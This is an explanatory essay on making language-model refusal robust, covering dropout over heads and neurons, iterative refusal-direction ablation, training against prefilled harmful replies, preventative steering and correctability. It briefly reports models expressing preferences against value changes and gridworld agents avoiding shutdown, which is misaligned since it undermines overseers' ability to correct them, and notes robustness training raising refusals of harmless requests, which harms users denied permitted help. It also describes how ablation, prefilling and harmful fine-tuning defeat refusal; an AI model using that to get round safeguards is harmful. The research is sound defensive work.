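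Training data rarely teach a model to refuse after the first few tokens of a response. People don't write examples that begin a harmful answer and then refuse, and a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalised for what it would write after a harmful opening. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that the training signal is concentrated in the first tokens and decays after them.

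Repetitive openings may narrow refusal inside the network too. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026), a case study of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, found that repetitive openings concentrated the changes made by training in a few directions. More varied openings could raise the stable rank of those changes, and refusal was then harder to ablate. Stable rank is 1 when a single direction has the whole change and 3 when three directions share it equally.

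Having several refusal directions doesn't guarantee redundancy. Coalson and Hong (2026) note in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that models represent refusal along more than one direction, yet ablating a single direction sharply weakened refusal in all four models they tested.

### Training with components switched off

Dropout favours redundant solutions. If it switches off each attention head at random half the time during training, a refusal that depends on one head fails on half of the examples, and training keeps correcting it. If any one of five heads is enough, refusal fails only when all five are off, which happens about 3% of the time.

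Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, applied this to four chat models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on its own responses to 256 harmful instructions, dropping half of the heads in every layer, and on its own answers to ordinary instructions with no heads dropped. Afterwards, the rate of harmful answers rose much more slowly as the researchers ablated heads. In three of the models, the rate of harmful answers under four kinds of adversarial prompt fell from 38–100% to at most 2%. In the fourth, Qwen2-7B, it fell to 1–21%.

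Scores on seven benchmarks fell by at most 2.5 percentage points, and refusals of harmless requests changed by at most 2.4 points in either direction. But the main comparison is with the original models, so some of the benefit may come from the extra safety training rather than from dropout.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, did compare their method with ordinary safety training. They kept the 8,000 MLP neurons that contributed most to refusal switched off throughout training. They also dropped 15% of the other neurons' activations at random, so that refusal could not settle in a new small group. After training, every neuron was back on. The table shows how many of 313 harmful requests each model answered when the researchers disabled neurons that supported refusal:

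| Model | Original | Ordinary safety training | Distributed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 279 | 245 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 270 | 255 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 176 | 22 | 7 |

Nearly all of the protection came from the distributed training in the Qwen models, but most of it came from ordinary training in the Llama model. Scores on science questions, arithmetic and truthfulness did not fall in any of the seven Qwen and Llama models in the main comparison, though those tests don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests.

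### Rebuilding refusal along new directions

Coalson and Hong spread refusal over directions instead of components. Their training repeats three steps:

1. Find a direction whose ablation disables refusal in the current model.
2. Ablate it at every layer and token, together with all the directions from earlier rounds.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests despite the ablation, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

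This method removes the main pathway so that training creates a backup, whereas conditional co-ablation removes it to find an existing one. After up to ten rounds, the average rate of harmful answers to six kinds of adversarial prompt fell from 28.4% to 1.6% across five models. With four other training defences, the rate was between 2.1% and 11.1%, and the difference between this method and the best of them was not statistically significant.

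Average accuracy on general benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 62.9%. The models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The share of these requests they answered fell from 92% to 80% on average, and from 72% to 46% for Llama 2 7B. Each model's share is based on only 50 prompts.

To test for redundancy, Coalson and Hong cumulatively ablated the ten training directions from Llama 3 8B. Harmful answers rose from 0% to only 1%. In a comparison model, trained with only the newest direction ablated in each round, harmful answers rose to 97%. Both models had learned several directions that could trigger refusal, but only the first model could refuse without any of them.

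Only three of the ten directions made the model refuse more than 90% of harmless requests when added individually, and the last five were hardly active on harmful prompts, so the model may not have had ten working pathways. Ablating a single direction from a separate gradient-based search raised harmful answers to 17%, compared with 93% in the original model. A test that uses only the directions from training can therefore make refusal look more robust than it is.

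### Refusal that holds later in a reply

The same Llama model also gave a harmful answer more than 83% of the time when its reply already began by agreeing to a harmful request. The rate was at most 5.5% in three of the other models. Spreading refusal over several directions therefore doesn't ensure that a model will still refuse after the first words of its reply.

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They wrote 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the refusal came at the start of the reply, and otherwise it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also trained the model on ordinary instructions paired with its original answers, which helped preserve its other abilities.

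| Tokens of harmful answer already present | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

On a test of ordinary instructions, the model's win rate against an older model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. That test can miss an increase in refusals of harmless requests that look harmful. Coalson and Hong found that this kind of training reduced the share of such requests that Llama 2 7B answered from 72% to 30%, and the share that Llama 3 8B answered from 98% to 26%. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B showed no such fall, but Gemma also gained little protection.

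The order of the training examples may also help. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that, averaged across three models, staged training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training between tokens 20 and 100. It is easier to train a model to suppress the next harmful token than to recover fully, and in experiments on recovery from steering, fine-tuning on self-correction produced more correction attempts but no more success.

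### What a shared cause does to three pathways

Suppose that a model has three pathways for refusal, that any one of them is enough, and that each fails on 10% of harmful requests. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of requests. If half of each pathway's failures come from a cause that disables all three, they fail together about 5% of the time. In general,

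chance that all fail = s + (1 − s)qⁿ

where s is the chance of the shared cause, q is each pathway's chance of failing without it, and n is the number of pathways. Here s is 0.05 and q is about 0.053. Seven more pathways would leave the result at 5%, whereas cutting the shared part from half of the failures to a tenth would lower it to about 1.1%. A shared cause has the same effect here as cross-resistance has in drug treatment.

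Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to whole safety methods. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases when their failures are independent, and 10% of the time when their failures always coincide. Dung and Mai judged seven methods against seven possible causes of failure and concluded that training on human feedback, on AI feedback and on supervision from weaker models share almost all of their weaknesses. They based these judgements on theory, and nobody has measured the overlap.

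Redundancy can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. If each of three pathways wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests and any one can trigger a refusal, the model refuses 14% of them when the errors are independent and 5% when they coincide. Pathways with independent errors therefore refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, which may be part of the reason some of these training methods made models refuse too much.

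### Measuring the shared part by joint ablation

An experimenter can estimate the overlap by ablating all the pathways but one, recording the prompts on which refusal fails, and then restoring the others. With 1,000 harmful prompts, the two cases above would give these expected failures:

| Pathways left on | Independent failures | Half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 |
| A and B | 10 | 53 |
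| A, B and C | 1 | 50 |

The first row is the same in both cases, so testing pathways one at a time can't reveal a shared cause. The prompts on which all three pathways fail may share a topic, language or format. The experimenter can also leave all three pathways on and ablate earlier components, to look for an input that all three depend on, as the name movers and their backups depend on the S-inhibition heads.

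Coalson and Hong's cumulative ablation shows that some mechanism still works after the known directions are removed, but it doesn't measure how often each pathway fails alone. Any estimate of how often pathways fail also applies only to the kinds of prompt tested. Llama 3 8B seemed to have almost no shared failures on plain harmful requests, but starting its reply with agreement defeated whatever pathways it had.

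### Steering during fine-tuning

Data that teach a useful behaviour can also teach an unwanted one. Preventative steering tries to stop this by adding a vector for the unwanted trait during training and removing it afterwards. Suppose fitting the examples requires a value of 10 along the trait's direction, and the model starts at 2. Ordinary training raises the value by 8. If the vector adds 12, the total starts at 14, and training lowers it by 4. Removing the vector then leaves the model at −2.

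In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found this reversal of the training signal in all the traits and models they tested. The reversal is only part of the explanation, because cancelling the signal along that direction weakened the protection but did not eliminate it.

Their main test fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on answers full of manipulation and cruelty, with the vector added at one layer. A judge scored the model's "evil" from 0 to 100:

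| Training | Moderate data | Intense data |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.3 | 91.7 |
| Preventative steering | 1.3 | 33.3 |

A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, so the effect depends on the vector's direction. Steering also reduced the trait in a model that already had it. After more training on the intense data, the model scored 61 points lower with steering than without.

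Steering can also suppress harmless learning. Grant and colleagues wrote the harmful answers in capital letters, as a stand-in for something harmless that a developer might want the model to learn. Without steering, the model learned to write 99.4% of its text in capitals, and with steering only 50.8%. Stronger steering removed nearly all of the evil trait but also stopped the model from learning capitals. Most of the remaining trait disappeared when the system prompt differed from the one in training, so a test with a new system prompt could miss it.

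Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked what else the method changes. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught hallucination, which raised the hallucination score to between 89% and 100%. The table compares no steering with the strongest steering:

| Model | Hallucination with steering | Harmful answers without steering | Harmful answers with steering |
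|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Steering changed refusal far more than the trait it was meant to prevent. The hallucination data seem to have weakened refusal, and steering may have counteracted that. General knowledge scores varied by at most 2.1 points and coherence did not fall, so neither measure would have revealed the change in refusal. For sycophancy, the safety tests gave conflicting results on whether the models had become safer. Each result comes from a single run, but the shifts in the table are too large to dismiss as noise.

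### Hard to remove, hard to correct

Training that protects a behaviour works equally well if the behaviour is a mistake. If a developer has built a model's refusal to answer ordinary medical questions into ten pathways, for example, that refusal will be harder to remove. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) found that training on beneficial traits made those traits harder to dislodge with harmful prompts. Nothing obvious in such training would limit the effect to well-chosen traits.

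One reply is that developers can keep a documented way to retrain the model. They would save a copy from before the protective training, the data and settings they used, and a tested procedure for reversing that training. This is plausible because a model can resist prompts or ablations without resisting changes to its weights. Qi and colleagues' model was much better at refusing after a reply had begun with harmful text, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its refusal.

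Another safeguard, which a developer can switch off, limits how far fine-tuning can change the probabilities of a reply's first five tokens. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time without the limit and 4.6% with it. When the model was fine-tuned on arithmetic, the limit lowered its accuracy by 4.3 points, but Gemma's accuracy did not fall. A company that runs fine-tuning for its customers could apply the limit to their fine-tuning and lift it for its own corrections. Once the weights are public, however, anyone can fine-tune the model without the limit.

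Retraining to correct a mistaken refusal may only add an inhibitor that hides it and leaves its pathways intact, so the developer should run the same relearning tests as for any other removed behaviour. How easily a behaviour can be corrected also depends on when the model learned it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviours learned in fine-tuning, while those learned in pretraining lasted much better. A behaviour that may need correcting is therefore safer to add late in training.

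The reply is weaker if a model acts to avoid correction. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models expressed stronger preferences against having their values changed, but the results don't show that current models actively resist such changes. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to modify a goal so that an agent pursuing it will accept updates. The method worked in gridworlds (simple simulated environments) where standard training produced agents that avoided shutdown requests. Until it is clear whether the method works in language models, it makes sense to reserve the strongest protection for a few narrow behaviours that developers are unlikely to regret, and to check for excessive refusal before adding that protection.

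### Layers modelled on the immune system

*Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) draws on immunology for ways to combine safeguards. The immune system uses many types of cell, remembers past infections, and eliminates cells that react too strongly to the body's own tissue. Reis and La Cava propose combining methods that examine a model's outputs with methods that examine its activations, and suppressing detectors that raise too many false alarms. They also recommend that developers align a model with one kind of method and check it with another. The results from Llama 3 8B support this advice, since the failure rate appeared to be 1% when measured with the ten directions from training, but the separate search found 17%.

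Reis and La Cava offer a perspective with no experiments of their own, and they acknowledge that layers add computing costs, false alarms and results that are hard to interpret together. Other proposals are more specific:

- *From static to adaptive* (2025) uses a model's activations to detect adversarial prompts, simulates a response, and updates a memory of past cases.
- *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) describes six layers of defence for AI agents, from hardware that verifies an agent's identity to threat information that agents share.
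- *AgentAntibody* (2026) stores defences against malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, and adapts them to each user. In three test settings with four models, it improved both security and usefulness, and its protection increased with use.

These systems put detectors and memory around a model, so even good results wouldn't show that redundancy inside a network works like redundancy in an immune system. Their layers can fail on the same inputs, just as internal pathways can. A convincing test would measure how often every layer misses the same harmful request, and how often at least one layer blocks a harmless one.
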